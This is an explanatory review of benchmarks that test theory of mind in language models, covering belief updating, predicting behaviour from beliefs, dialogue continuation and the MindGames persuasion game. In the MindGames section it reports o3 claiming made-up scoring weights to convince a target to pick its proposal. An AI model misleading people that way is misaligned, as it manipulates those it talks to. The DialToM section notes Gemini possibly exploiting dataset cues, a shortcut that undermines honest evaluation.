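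The models picked the right turn 67.5 per cent of the time, so they had not simply overlooked the change. Characters often made this easier by marking a change of mind with a word like "actually" or "wait". Nguyen and colleagues compare the pattern to recency bias in human memory, where recent information displaces what came before. They didn't test reasoning models. A model that wrote down each belief as it appeared could refer to both the earlier and later beliefs when it answered, so written reasoning seems likely to help here.

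Yet chain of thought brought no overall benefit on DynToM, a benchmark that also requires models to compare earlier and later mental states. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to write 1,100 stories, each with five linked scenes containing dialogue. Some questions ask what a character believes, feels or intends in one scene, and others ask whether, how or why that changed. In one story, John feels inferior in the first scene but respected in the second, because Beverly has praised his expertise.

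GPT-4o correctly answered 80.9 per cent of questions about a belief in one scene, but only 44.5 per cent of those about changes in belief. People scored 83.8 and 77.6 per cent. With chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 79.2 and 44.5 per cent, and the average across all ten models and all questions went from 33.0 to 32.8 per cent. Xiao and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it often analysed each scene at length without comparing the scenes. None of the ten was a reasoning model. Systems built to maintain mental states across events have since done far better. In *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026), one such system scored 96.5 per cent on 1,420 of the questions.

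Xiao and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty came from the length of the stories. GPT-4o did worse on changes in the middle of a story than on those near the beginning or end, a known weakness of language models with long texts. In stories extended to seven scenes, it correctly answered only 26 per cent of questions about the change between the third and fourth scenes. Removing the last three scenes, which those questions weren't about, raised its score to 47 per cent, so a large share of the errors in the longest stories came from losing track of facts in the text. In the standard five-scene stories, however, removing the last scene raised scores by only one to three points, so length explains little of the gap between 80.9 and 44.5.

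### Changing a belief that should stand

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) isolates the problem posed by Ines's remark about a lie-in, using short stories rather than conversations. In one story, Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. She has good reason to change her mind if she tastes almond in the foam, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, because the barista may have used it for someone else. Other clues are irrelevant to the belief.

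The 18 models usually accepted strong evidence, but they often accepted weak evidence too, and this was a more common error than failing to update. GPT-4o was right 69 percentage points more often when a clue justified changing a belief than when the clue was relevant but too weak. The gap was still 46 points for MiniMax-M2.5, a 2026 model that was the most accurate overall at saying whether a belief should change. When a strong and a weak clue of the same type were compared within the same story, models judged both correctly in only 26.7 per cent of pairs.

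Part of this may be disagreement about how much evidence is enough to change a belief. On a Bayesian view, the carton should make Noor slightly less sure about the oat milk, which a yes-or-no question can't record. Chan and colleagues allow for this by treating "no change" as compatible with some loss of confidence. They also asked models what the character now believed. After a weak clue, 49.4 per cent of answers gave the new belief outright, and another 25.9 per cent described the character as uncertain. The carton might reasonably make Noor doubt that the milk is oat, but it doesn't justify concluding that it is almond.

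Chain of thought had mixed effects. In a harder version with an added distracting clue, it made GPT-4o 9.8 points better at rejecting weak evidence and 2.3 points better at accepting strong evidence. It made DeepSeek-R1 9.1 points better at accepting strong evidence but 3.1 points worse at rejecting weak evidence. R1 already reasons before it answers, so its figures measure the effect of an extra instruction to think step by step, which may be quite different from the effect of reasoning itself.

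Models also answered too early in NegotiationToM, often naming a camper's favourite item before anyone had revealed it. Chain of thought made this less common in most models.

The problem also appears when a model takes part in the conversation and has to remember what a user wants. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models coding, maths and similar tasks in instalments, and the models completed 55.4 per cent of them correctly. When the user proposed a change and then withdrew it, accuracy fell to 47.4 per cent, although the task was the same. When the user added a harmless clarification at that point instead, accuracy fell to 51.0 per cent, so roughly half the loss came from the extra conversation and the rest from the abandoned proposal.

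### After the first mistake

DynToM offers some evidence on how errors carry forward. Xiao and colleagues grouped each question about a change with the simpler questions it depends on, such as what the character believed in each scene. When GPT-4o got all the simpler questions right, it still got the change wrong about half the time. When it missed at least one, it got the change wrong roughly four times in five. Early errors may cause later ones, but difficult stories would produce the same pattern by making every question harder. When the model got the change right despite an earlier mistake, it had perhaps matched words in the story to one of the options.

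A more direct test is to have a model answer questions as the story unfolds. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 591 illustrated stories modelled on a psychological test for children. After each answer, the model is told whether it was right and then given the next part of the story.

In one four-part story, Leo tells his mother he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he'd like a blue robot, but the shop is too noisy for her to hear. The race cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot instead. She hands him the bag and apologises that the shop didn't have the toy he asked for, and Leo is sad because he thinks she means the robot. When he opens the bag, he is surprised, and the model has to explain why.

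For 399 of the stories, the text contains everything needed to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly in 93.2 per cent of these when it saw only the text, and GPT-5.4 did so in 87.5 per cent. People did so in 76.1 per cent, partly because some overlooked details or read too much into a story. In stories like Leo's, the scores were only 57.1 per cent for Claude, 47.6 for GPT-5.4 and 25.0 for people. The percentages imply that there were just 21 such stories. The most common mistake was to say that Leo believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind. He actually thought she had heard him, which is why her apology misled him. Many of the children who were asked about Murat and Ayla made the same kind of mistake.

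Mistakes earlier in these stories rarely spoiled the next answer. With text alone, GPT-5.4 made five errors that were followed by feedback and got the next question right every time. GPT-4o recovered in all seven of its cases, and the small Llama 3.2 11B in 22 of 29. But much of this recovery is due to the feedback. If a model gets the first question about Leo wrong, it is told that his mother didn't hear him and still thinks he wants the car. Ordinary conversations don't come with such feedback, and CoMMET has no version without it, so these results can't show how long an uncorrected mistake would last.

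## Does recognising a belief lead to predicting what the person will do?

If Karl thinks breakfast is at nine when it is at ten, we can predict that he will come down an hour early. In the Bayesian account, predicting the action takes only one more calculation after inferring the belief. Language models often get this step wrong, correctly answering that someone doesn't know a fact but then predicting that the person will act as if they knew it.

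Gu and colleagues designed SimpleToM to measure this gap. Each of its 1,147 stories has two sentences. The first states a hidden fact, such as the mould in Mary's can of Pringles, and the second describes someone acting without knowing it. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer that Mary can't see into the can. It then answers three questions, about Mary's awareness, her behaviour and whether she acted reasonably. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

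Language models wrote 3,600 stories for the benchmark, and the researchers kept only those that three annotators all judged valid in every respect. People therefore agree on the right answers, so unclear stories are a less likely explanation for low scores.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for nine of the 22 model settings tested. The first three rows are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models.

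| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| o1, high effort | 98.7 | 60.2 | 33.3 |
| o3-mini | 85.4 | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

All of these models were much better at recognising what a character knew than at predicting what the character would do, and GPT-4o's predictions were no better than guessing. Most judgement scores were well below 50, meaning the models usually called it unreasonable for Mary to buy chips she had no reason to suspect.

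The two best predictors of behaviour were reasoning models, but reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap. GPT-5 scored 64.4 per cent on behaviour, the same as Claude 3 Opus, a non-reasoning model from 2024. The fairest comparison is between o1 at its usual effort setting and o1 at high effort, because the model is the same. More effort raised its behaviour score by 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

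### Reminding a model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues tried three ways of helping ordinary models. In the first, they gave the model a general instruction to consider everyone's mental states. In the second, they told it to think step by step. In the third, they asked it whether Mary was aware of the mould, then included that question and the model's answer in the prompt for the next question.

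| Model and question | No help | General instruction | Step by step | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5 | 47.3 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | 58.2 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3 | 14.9 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgement | 10.0 | 9.9 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

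The reminder helped far more with behaviour than chain of thought did, even though the model had already inferred everything in it. One of GPT-4o's failures suggests why. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. The neighbour doesn't know about the snake and would probably offer to help. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, wrote that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. Its response included three numbered steps and a list of considerations but did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

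Chain of thought lets a model use a belief in its reasoning before it answers, but the model still has to recognise that the belief matters unless a reminder points this out. A story that begins with a venomous snake probably makes the belief's relevance harder to recognise, since readers expect the snake to affect what happens next.

The judgement scores are harder to interpret because "Was that reasonable?" can also mean "Was that a good idea?", and buying mouldy chips is a bad idea. Bloom and German thought children might misread the Sally and Anne question in a similar way. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread the question this way, that could explain why a reminder of what the character knew raised its score by almost 60 points.

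SimpleToM also has no stories in which the main character knows the hidden fact. The right answers are therefore always that the character is unaware, will act accordingly, and behaved reasonably. A model that tended to answer "no" would do very well on awareness and very badly on judgement, without understanding anything about the character. This bias may affect the smallest models most. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8 per cent on awareness, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1 per cent. The behaviour question is less prone to this problem because its options describe two actions.

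Scores also varied widely across the ten types of story situation. Models predicted behaviour almost as well as they recognised awareness in stories about health-care products, but much worse in many other settings. Three of the stronger ordinary models judged actions more accurately when a story involved a misleading container. Gu and colleagues note that these stories resemble a classic test in which a child finds something unexpected in a Smarties tube, so the models may have been matching a familiar pattern.

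### Missing ability or unused knowledge?

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, consider two explanations for the gap. A model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or it may have the relevant knowledge but use it inconsistently. If the second explanation is right, help given when the question is asked should recover much of the lost accuracy.

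They tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using the reminder and a method they call test-time training. Before each question, this method takes another question from the same family of stories, together with its correct answer, and trains a small set of extra weights on it. With P standing for the probability the model gives to an option, each training step reduces this quantity:

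−log [ P(correct option) / sum of P over all options ]

If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.06, the correct option's share of the total is 0.25. Training pushes this share towards 1. After three steps, the model answers the new question, and the program then resets the extra weights.

The table shows percentage accuracy on SimpleToM. The last two columns give scores with no help, with the reminder, and with the reminder plus training.

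| Model | Awareness, no help | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 28.9, 63.2, 69.7 | 26.2, 34.0, 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4 | 50.7, 62.0, 66.4 | 74.0, 85.4, 86.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0 | 69.6, 74.8, 77.3 | 3.1, 17.6, 18.7 |

Without help, Llama recognised almost every character's ignorance but predicted fewer than a third of their actions. Its average score over the three questions was 51.5 per cent, which could be mistaken for guessing. The reminder more than doubled its behaviour score, and training added another 6.5 points.

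The reminder is the best evidence that models have information they don't use, because the model itself produced everything in it. This failure could explain nearly all of the gap in predicting behaviour for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached 96.9 per cent in Gu and colleagues' test. It can't explain all of the gap for Llama, which still got more than a third of its predictions wrong when the right belief was almost always in its prompt.

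Gains from training are weaker evidence, because training gives the model a correct answer to learn from. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their training results can't prove that the model already had the knowledge when its score improves, or that it lacks the ability when errors remain. When they trained the extra weights on the stories without the answers, Llama's overall score rose only from 51.5 to 51.7 per cent.

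Adding an example question with its answer to the prompt, with no training, raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0 per cent but lowered its judgement score to 14.0. The example was always a behaviour question, and its right answer was always what an unaware person would do. Llama may have learned from it which kind of option to choose, without getting better at reasoning about what characters know. A similar example raised GPT-oss-20B's judgement score from 3.1 to 26.8 per cent, still far below chance.

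These experiments can't show whether written reasoning would have helped. Saxena and colleagues didn't have the models write answers to these questions. Instead, they calculated the probability each model assigned to each option and took the more probable one as its answer. Their chain-of-thought condition added an instruction to think step by step, but the program scored the options before the model could write any steps. GPT-oss-20B is a reasoning model, so its 3.1 per cent on judgement may not reflect how well it performs in normal use.

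The scoring method matters a great deal for small models. Two teams tested both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on judgement and ranked them in opposite order. Gu and colleagues found that Llama scored 54.6 per cent and Qwen 23.4, while Saxena and colleagues found that Llama scored 26.2 and Qwen 74.0. Both teams found a wide gap between awareness and behaviour in both models, but the exact sizes of the gaps are not very reliable.

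Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, the benchmark of changing mental states. The DynToM questions they count as "applied" ask how a mental state changed, not what a character will do next. Llama's overall accuracy rose from 19.7 to 32.6 per cent when the prompt included a few answered questions about the same story, but was only 22.0 per cent when the prompt instead included a table of the correct mental states in every scene, for use on the applied questions. The answered questions contained fewer facts than the table but helped more, so much of their benefit probably came from showing Llama how to answer such questions.

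The researchers don't know whether their results would hold for larger models. Gu and colleagues' results partly answer that question, since GPT-5 and o1 also show a wide gap. But in their main comparison, Gu and colleagues gave the reminder test only to ordinary models, so it doesn't show how much reminding GPT-5 of its own answer would narrow its gap.

### Choosing what comes next in a real conversation

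In SimpleToM, an action usually follows from one fact the character doesn't know, but real people act on several beliefs, wishes and feelings at once. DialToM, a 2026 benchmark, tests this with excerpts from real conversations. Some are counselling sessions about habits such as drinking. In others, a helper supports someone in distress, or one person tries to persuade another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children.

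In the first task, a model reads an excerpt and picks the statement that best describes one speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust in the other speaker. In the second, it reads a profile of six such statements, without the conversation they came from, and picks which of four stretches of dialogue comes next. The correct one is what the two people actually said. GPT-4o wrote the other three and the statements in the profile. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either task.

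The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the 14 models, in the order counselling, emotional support and persuasion.

| Model | Recognising mental states | Choosing what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.7, 99.2, 98.8 | 83.1, 80.5, 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5, 97.2, 95.0 | 38.2, 29.1, 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 93.5, 95.2, 95.3 | 14.7, 16.3, 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.7, 97.7, 98.8 | 10.3, 11.8, 10.3 |
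| Mistral 24B | 61.1, 68.6, 74.3 | 5.9, 4.9, 7.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83 per cent on the second task. Of the other 13 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat guessing overall, with about 28 per cent. The DialToM paper describes most of the scores as near chance, but many are far below it. Mistral 24B chose the right continuation about 6 per cent of the time, so it must have consistently favoured wrong ones.

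One of the published examples suggests that the profile often doesn't determine the answer. The profile describes someone whose former partner keeps contacting them. They feel exhausted, want the contact to stop and are thinking of blocking their ex. In the real conversation, the helper suggested a certified letter asking the ex to stop. In GPT-4o's alternatives, the helper suggests recording each incident, seeing a professional, or talking to people who have been through something similar. All four options fit the profile, and none mentions blocking. Much of each option is also the helper's speech, although the profile describes only the other person.

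Gemini 3 Pro may therefore have used clues besides the profile. It could have recognised human speech among alternatives written by a language model. In one counselling example, an option includes the stammer "to-to hang out", while the other three read smoothly. In one reasoning trace, Gemini wrote that the profile in datasets like this usually interprets the correct segment, and it pointed to an option whose wording closely matches the stated belief. Choosing an answer this way isn't the same as predicting what someone will do. Running the task without any profile would show how often the other clues are enough.

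To check whether Gemini 3 Pro had memorised the conversations, which come from public datasets, the developers replaced each profile with one that contradicted the conversation, making "none of the above" the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro chose it between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, so its answers depend on the profile. But Mistral 24B chose it at least 97 per cent of the time, despite failing almost completely at the main task. Noticing that a profile clashes with every option is evidently much easier than finding the continuation that really happened.

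The missing conversation explains some of the difficulty. On a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 27.9 to 65.0 per cent when it was given the full conversation as well as the profile. GPT-5 scored only 22.5 per cent even with the conversation. When the developers provided only the profile but replaced the wrong options with dialogue on unrelated subjects, GPT-5 scored 94.9 per cent on counselling. It could therefore match a profile to a topic, but not choose between continuations on the same topic.

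### Can people answer these questions?

Human checkers reviewed 1,000 of the second task's questions, and the developers kept 523. They kept only 136 of the 400 counselling questions. Removing unclear questions is reasonable, but the number removed suggests that a profile often fits several continuations.

To show that the remaining questions have clear answers, the developers gave 20 of the counselling questions to a licensed counsellor, who got them all right. One of the developers, who has experience in assessing such sessions, got 16 right, as did Gemini 3 Pro. A perfect score on 20 questions isn't a very precise measure, because someone whose true accuracy was 86 per cent would achieve it about one time in 20. The counsellor may also have recognised what a real session sounds like, and neither expert tried the questions on emotional support or persuasion.

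On the first task, crowd workers recognised mental states only 24 to 32 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give, although they had supposedly qualified by scoring at least 80 per cent on a version of the same task. When several workers got a question wrong, they nearly always chose the same wrong option. The developers attribute this to tempting wrong options, but a scoring error could produce the same pattern. If the answer key listed the options in a different order from the one the workers saw, workers who all chose the right statement would match the key only about a quarter of the time. Until someone rules this out, it is doubtful that models recognise mental states in these conversations better than ordinary people do.

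### Answers hidden in reasoning traces

Gemini 3 Pro's lead could also come from reasoning before it answered. The prompt told models to output only a letter, so models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4.1 and Mistral 24B, couldn't reason in writing first. But built-in reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models too.

The developers tested whether reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 would help weaker models. They took both models' traces for the 136 counselling questions, cut the last five sentences from each trace to remove the final answer, and gave the rest to two small models along with the same questions.

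| Model answering | No trace | GPT-5's trace | Gemini 3 Pro's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 5.9 | 9.6 | 82.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 6.6 | 10.3 | 83.8 |

The two models improved by 76 and 77 points when given Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning traces. The developers conclude that Gemini reasons from mental states to behaviour in a way that other models can use when it is written out for them.

However, the shortened traces could still reveal the answer, because the developers kept the passages where Gemini compared and rejected options by name. One trace, for a question whose answer is C, includes the phrase "Option C stands out". In another, for a question whose answer is D, Gemini rejects A, B and C.

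The scores are roughly what we would expect if each small model simply chose whichever option the trace seemed to favour. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.1 per cent of these questions right, and both small models given its traces ended up within a point of that. GPT-5 got 14.7 per cent, and the small models given its traces stayed close to 10.

Gemini's traces may still contain better reasoning. In a separate comparison of 50 pairs of Gemini and GPT-5 traces, with references to the options masked, Claude Opus 4.8 rated Gemini's higher, especially for checking the chosen option against the whole profile. But five of GPT-5's traces were about something unrelated to the profile, so a technical fault may have lowered GPT-5's scores.

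A better test would give the small models Gemini's trace for one question as a worked example, then ask them a different question. They would have to apply the trace's reasoning to options that aren't in it.

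## What happens when a model must find out beliefs before it can act on them?

MindGames, a persuasion game that Moore and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets a model ask people questions, which SimpleToM and similar benchmarks don't. In both versions of the game, a persuader tries to change a choice that a target is about to make. The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the revealed version, but has to ask in the hidden version.

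### Nine facts, four of them unknown

Each game is about a policy question, such as how to govern AI language models or whether a school should stop serving meat. Each of the three proposals increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three attributes, which in the AI game are safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target knows only five.

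The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. It scores a proposal by adding up the effects it knows about:

score = Σ (value of the attribute × effect on the attribute)

The value is 1 for an attribute the target likes, −1 for one it dislikes and 0 for one it doesn't care about. An increase counts as 1, a decrease as −1, and no effect as 0. The target picks the proposal with the highest score, and in a tie it keeps whichever it preferred first.

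Suppose the persuader wants A, and the target likes all three attributes. The table shows the effects of each proposal, including the four the target doesn't know about.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) |
| C | −1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 |

What the target chooses depends on what the persuader tells it.

| What the persuader discloses | A | B | C | Choice |
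|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, after a tie |
| C decreases safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | C, after a tie |
| Both of these facts | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Both, plus B's two advantages | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader therefore wins by disclosing one good fact about A and one bad fact about C. If it also discloses both of B's advantages, it loses permanently, because the target never forgets a fact and the persuader has none left to disclose.

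Moore and colleagues used a program to generate thousands of games with this structure and picked 100. In every one, the persuader loses if it says nothing, discloses everything, or talks only about its own proposal. The target's knowledge and values vary from game to game. If the target in the example disliked speed, learning that A increases speed would make A less appealing to it.

The target is a simple program. GPT-4o reads each message from the persuader and labels any disclosures and appeals. Disclosures are statements that give the target a fact about a proposal, and appeals are questions about what the target knows or values. The program repeats disclosures back and answers appeals truthfully. It gives no other information, and rhetoric has no effect on it.

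The persuader has eight messages of up to 300 characters each. One message is enough to win in the revealed version, and two are enough in the hidden version, where the persuader can first ask what the target likes and what it knows about each proposal, then disclose the right two facts. The persuader therefore has plenty of messages to spare for questions, and the target always answers truthfully.

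A persuader who disclosed facts at random would rarely win. If it picks n facts, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both facts that favour B. The bracketed part is the chance of then picking both useful facts from the remaining seven. The result peaks at 7.5 per cent, when n is six. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10 per cent and counted a persuader as beating chance only if it did significantly better than that.

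### With and without the answers

For the 2025 paper, 124 people recruited online played about 200 games of each version, and each model played 200. In 2026, Moore and colleagues had o3, a newer reasoning model from OpenAI, play the same game and compared its results with the earlier human ones. The table shows the percentage of games each persuader won.

| Persuader | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
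| People | 22 | 29 |
| o1-preview | 78 | 10, 18 or 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 70 | similar to o1-preview |
| GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models | 20 or less | similar to o1-preview |
| o3 | 65 | 6 |

The revealed results are some of the best evidence that long written reasoning can help a model act on someone's beliefs. The two reasoning models in the 2025 study won at least three times as often as the ordinary ones. The ordinary models also wrote a chain of thought before each message, but the prompt limited it to about 300 characters (roughly 50 words), which left little room to work out what the target would choose after each of several possible disclosures. The comparison is between different models, though, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

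In the hidden version, the reasoning models lost this advantage. It is unclear how badly o1-preview did, because the 2025 paper gives three incompatible figures. It reports that o1-preview gained 68 points when the target's mental states were revealed, which implies a score of 10 per cent when they were hidden. It also reports that people scored 11 points higher than o1-preview, which implies 18 per cent. Later, it compares a score on another version of the game with a usual score of 20. No table in the appendix resolves the discrepancy.

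The paper's statistics fit 18 per cent best. With about 200 games each, scores of 29 and 18 per cent should give a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 2.6, close to the 2.75 that Moore and colleagues report, whereas 29 and 10 per cent would give about 5. If the games were independent, 36 wins in 200 would be clearly better than 10 per cent, but the paper's test, which allows for differences between the five policy questions, found no significant difference from 10 per cent (p = 0.133). The evidence that o1-preview did worse than people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was guessing.

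The result for o3, a newer model, is clearer. The model won only 6 per cent of hidden games, slightly below the baseline (p = 0.078), so it had not solved the problem.

People weren't very good at the game either. Some won every time and others never did, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions. Seeing the target's mental states didn't significantly change people's results. A persuader who fully understood the game would win almost every time in both versions.

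### Telling first and asking later

The opening messages show one reason the models lost. In the hidden version, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. People were more likely to start by asking questions. On average, they asked about one of the target's values and 1.7 of the facts it might know in their first message, while o1-preview asked about 0.6 of each.

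The persuader can't take back a fact it has disclosed. In about an eighth of hidden games, o1-preview disclosed so much that it could no longer win, which almost never happened in revealed games. But it lost around 80 per cent or more of hidden games, so in most of its losses it could still have changed the target's mind.

People won no games after their first message, but their success rate rose to 20 per cent by the third and 29 per cent by the eighth, while the models did about as well after one message as after eight. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a similar weakness in tasks that don't involve persuasion. When 15 models received their instructions over several turns instead of all at once, their performance dropped by an average of 39 per cent, and models that made a mistake early tended not to recover.

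Failing to ask questions seems to be only part of why models lose. That explanation fits the 2025 results fairly well, since the models asked about everything they needed to know in at most 23 per cent of games, compared with about 40 per cent for people. But o3 did ask questions. The table shows the average number of appeals and disclosures per game.

| Persuader and version | Appeals | Disclosures |
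|---|---|---|
| People, revealed | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| People, hidden | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3, revealed | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| o3, hidden | 4.7 | 5.3 |

In hidden games, where players couldn't see the target's mental states, o3 made about three-quarters as many appeals as people did but more than twice as many disclosures. People asked many more questions in these games than when the mental states were visible, and disclosed about the same number of facts. o3 asked a few more questions but also disclosed more facts, even though it had less information about which ones would help.

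The facts o3 disclosed helped it about as much as random ones would have. By Moore and colleagues' formula, a persuader who discloses five random facts should win 7.4 per cent of games, close to o3's 6 per cent. A persuader who discloses two or three random facts, about as many as people disclosed, should win only 2.5 to 4.9 per cent. People won 29 per cent, so they must have chosen their facts much better than chance.

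One of o3's published losses shows how it could fail even when it asked questions. The game was about AI policy, and o3's goal was to get the target to choose A. It began by telling the target that A would increase development speed and public trust, that B would slow development, and that C would damage trust. It did not ask about the target's values until its fourth message. The reply showed that the target disliked both speed and trust, so all four opening facts had counted against A or in favour of B or C.

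In its next message, o3 argued that faster progress would be good after all. Later it disclosed how all three proposals affected safety before asking how the target felt about safety, which the target also disliked. Finally, o3 claimed that the safety effects were worth ten points each and the other effects only three, added up the scores, and declared A the winner. This changed nothing, because the target counts every effect as one point. o3 never asked what the target already knew.

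In a hidden game about education, a person asked the target what it was choosing and what it liked before disclosing anything. The target disliked all three attributes. The person still made the mistake of telling it that A would improve student achievement, but then said that C would increase economic competitiveness and A would reduce it, and the target switched to A. Asking early didn't prevent the mistake, but the person could use the answer to pick better facts afterwards.

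### Changing the game

In 2025, Moore and colleagues also tried four variants of the hidden game to find out why the models failed. Each model played 20 games of each variant.

One variant added a hint to the instructions, with questions the persuader could ask and a promise of truthful answers. Another showed the model a complete game in which the persuader asked first and then disclosed only the facts it needed. In the third, the model filled in a form instead of writing freely. It could combine four kinds of move in one turn: asking what the target values, asking what it knows, asking which proposal it prefers, and disclosing facts. The last variant removed other minds from the story. The persuader was now a scientist seeking approval for an experiment from an automated screening system, and the attributes were supplies of caesium, molybdenum and selenium.

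The example game raised o1-preview's success rate to 60 per cent, and the form raised it to 80, about as high as in the revealed version. With only 20 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent with the example and from 56 to 94 per cent with the form. Both measured rates are still well above o1-preview's usual score, so it could evidently solve the hidden game with some help.

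DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the form, and the ordinary models didn't improve in any variant. The ordinary models did ask more questions, and in some cases they asked about all of the target's mental states in every game. But they then failed to pick the right facts, just as they had when they were shown the target's mental states. Winning a hidden game therefore requires both getting the information and working out what to do with it, and long reasoning seems to help mainly with the second.

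The form may have helped o1-preview because it made asking an obvious option and let the model communicate without accidentally disclosing anything. In ordinary messages, a sales pitch for A usually contains facts about A, as o3's did. The form also meant that GPT-4o no longer had to interpret the messages.

### Was the test fair to the models?

The hint made clear that the models could ask questions, but it didn't improve their performance, according to Moore and colleagues. Without it, the models may not have realised they could ask, since the standard instructions didn't suggest it. Those instructions did warn that the target might have any preferences and might not know everything about the proposals, and people who received them asked questions anyway. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) found a similar problem when reasoning models were given incomplete maths problems. They rarely asked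 for the missing information, and did so only about half the time even when explicitly told to.

Practice may also explain some of the difference between people and the models. People played up to five games each, so they could learn from earlier games, and some started winning after their first. The models were not shown their earlier games. When o1-preview was given one good example, it won about twice as often as people did on average. A fairer comparison would use only people's first games or show the models their earlier games.

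The target also doesn't say what it cares about until it is asked directly. Most people would volunteer this, and models learn from conversations between such people. Moore and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that this may have put o3 at a disadvantage. When a message contains neither a disclosure nor an appeal, the target gives a stock reply saying that it will answer questions about what it knows or likes, but a persuader who discloses something in every message never sees this hint.

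GPT-4o's mistakes could also have affected the results. A human rater checked its labels on 74 messages from the 2026 experiments. GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 messages that contained disclosures and 3 of the 17 that contained appeals, and had wrongly labelled one message as an appeal. When it misses a disclosure, the target never learns the fact, so a good move has no effect. But GPT-4o made the same kinds of judgements in the revealed version, where o3 won 65 per cent of games. GPT-4o's mistakes probably lowered scores in both versions and are unlikely to explain much of the gap between them.

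Working memory is another possible problem, because a persuader may have to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. In the revealed version, o3 was given them all from the start and did well, but in the hidden version it had to piece them together from the conversation.

o3 also had to plan without its earlier reasoning, since at each turn it had "only the messages from the current conversation in context". If it decided at the start to learn the target's values before disclosing anything, it would no longer have that plan when it wrote its next message, whereas people could remember theirs. The target's answers stayed in the conversation, so o3 could have worked out a new plan each time, but planning again at every turn gives it more chances to go wrong. Running the game again with the reasoning traces kept would show how much this matters. Lost reasoning can't explain why o1-preview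 disclosed so much in its first message, because it had not yet done any earlier reasoning.

### A problem with minds or with asking?

Moore and colleagues suspect that people use causal theory of mind, while o3 may have only the associative kind, which relies on rules of thumb. In the revealed version, o3 can do well by matching the facts it has to the preferences it is given. In the hidden version, it first has to identify what information about the target it lacks. The appeals and disclosures fit this account, because people seemed to adjust their questions to what they didn't know, while o3 kept disclosing facts whether or not it had information about what the target wanted.

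But a persuader could also win hidden games by always asking what the target likes and knows, then disclosing any unknown facts that make A look better or the target's current favourite look worse. This simple rule wins the example game above, and following it takes no more understanding of how beliefs cause choices than Grace needed to predict that Harold would walk to where he last saw the food truck. Success in the hidden version is therefore weaker evidence of causal understanding than Moore and colleagues suggest. Likewise, o3 may have failed only because it didn't come up with the rule.

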